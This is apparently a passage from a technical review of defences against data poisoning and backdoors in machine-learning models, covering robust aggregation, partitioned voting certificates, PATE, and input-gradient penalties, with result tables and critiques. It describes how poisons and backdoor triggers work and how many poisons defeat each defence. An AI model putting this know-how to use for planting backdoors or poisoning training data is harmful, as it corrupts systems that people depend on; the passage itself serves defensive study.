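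Hoang also tested two averages that the theorem doesn't cover, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values for each parameter. Error fell and then rose as the models grew, and the best model size shrank as the number of poisons grew. In linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisons among 5,002 points caused serious harm. However, the simulated attacker could send a new malicious gradient at every step, while a data poisoner has to commit to fixed examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that attackers who control gradients can damage a model's performance on new data more than data poisoners can, even if both attack optimally. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the danger from poisoned data.

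The theorem does not extend to neural networks. Hoang conjectures that a similar limit applies to classifiers, with H²/P² multiplied by the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit would be about 400,000 parameters, far fewer than the 11 million in a ResNet-18. But the gradients of real networks are not spread evenly over all directions, so Hoang expects arbitrary control to take more parameters than the formula gives. In the earlier experiments, poisoning 1% of the images defeated a gradient filter, which shows that robust averaging can fail in networks but does not test this formula.

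A better average might also avoid the problem. Hoang's argument depends on the useful part of each clipped gradient shrinking as the dimension grows. An average whose error stays small however high the dimension should keep pointing towards the clean minimum if there is enough clean data. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents an average with strong error bounds and a running time almost proportional to input size. In the paper's experiments, this average stopped many existing attacks with little loss of accuracy.

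### Training in separate parts

Sharded training splits the data into k parts and trains a separate model on each, so a poison can directly affect only one model. To delete the poison, the owner retrains that model without it. This is exact unlearning, and the compute it takes doesn't depend on how far the poison had moved the parameters.

The savings depend on how many poisons there are and where they landed. If the shards are of equal size and the poisons fall at random, the owner has to retrain on the following share of the data:

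| Shards | CIFAR-10 images per shard | 1 poison | 10 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 99% |
| 250 | 200 | 0.4% | 4% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 22% |

Deletion takes less computation with more shards, but each model learns from fewer examples. The owner also has to store all k models and run each one for every prediction.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the same structure into a defence that works even if nobody finds the poisons. They assign each example to a part by a fixed function of its content, so adding one example can't move the others to different parts. The k models then vote on each input. One added or deleted example can change only one vote, which narrows the gap between the top two classes by at most two. Ignoring ties, a prediction is therefore certain to survive up to

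(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

additions or deletions. If 140 of 250 models vote "cat" and 60 vote "dog", no 39 added poisons can change the answer. An altered image counts as one deletion and one addition, so the limit is about half as high for alterations.

In experiments, at least half the test images had a certificate against more than 500 images added to the training set on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 classifiers need more data, so models trained on small parts of the training set make more mistakes and disagree more often. A variant for flipped labels lets every model see all the images but only its own part's labels. With this variant, at least half the CIFAR-10 test images had a certificate against more than 300 flipped labels, but the certificate holds only if the training images themselves are trustworthy.

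*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poisoned data. The certificate compares votes on the same triggered image, so it can't protect against a trigger that already fools a clean model.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates from voting over parts by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisons. If so, voting over parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

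Certificates also guarantee much less accuracy than networks keep under known attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that finite aggregation with 1,200 parts certified none of the MNIST test images against 600 poisons, or 1% of the data. The best indiscriminate attack known at the time reduced an ordinary network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%, even with 3% poison. The certificate's result is almost unavoidable, because in plain voting 1,200 models can withstand 600 poisons only if all the models agree.

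In the backdoor experiments of Razmi and colleagues, voting also helped against an attack larger than its guarantee covers. They used PATE, in which "teacher" models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a final "student" model. The attacker had poisoned half of one class, about 2,500 images, while 200 teachers could certify robustness to at most about 100 added images. Requiring a large majority before the student could use a label blocked much of the attack with little loss of accuracy, presumably because the teachers often disagreed about images with the trigger. PATE normally adds noise to the votes for privacy, but it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and attack success without that noise.

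Using the student also avoids running many models for each prediction. But the student learns from all the teachers' votes, so removing a poison's influence exactly would mean retraining the student as well as the affected teacher.

### Penalising steep responses to the input

To counter the unusual sensitivity that a trigger creates, Granziol adds a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss:

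L + (κ/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖², averaged over the training data

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

In kernel regression, Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always increases the error on the training data. For a linear model, the penalty works like a stronger penalty on large weights. The argument that it suppresses poisons in deep networks is weaker, because it shows only that the penalty by itself shrinks the steepest directions and leaves out the training loss, which creates the backdoor. Granziol also argues that the penalty makes the near-clone regime rarer by increasing the kernel's length scale. This seems backwards, since a larger length scale makes more pairs of inputs count as near-clones.

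In experiments with the 110-layer network, stronger penalties made the L-shaped trigger less effective but always lowered clean accuracy. Random crops and flips, a standard form of data augmentation, did not stop the attack by themselves. Combining them with the penalty forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the training data.

The table shows results with augmentation and 2% of the training data poisoned.

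| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points but also brought the attack back. One possible reason is that the penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which nearly vanishes once the network fits an example confidently. A network that trains for longer fits its poisons better, so the penalty for keeping the trigger is smaller.

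Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the improvement in this table is small. Training five times as long raised accuracy by 1.4 points at an attack success of about 82% and did not raise it at about 71%. The results also don't support the paper's claim that its neural networks are the first to be immune to poisoning.

The experiments may underestimate how much augmentation helps. The code printed in the paper adds the trigger after cropping and flipping the image, so these changes never move or damage it. An attacker who plants images in a dataset has to add the trigger before the developer augments them. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes work by Borgnia and colleagues in which strong augmentation defended against both poisoning and backdoors without reducing accuracy.
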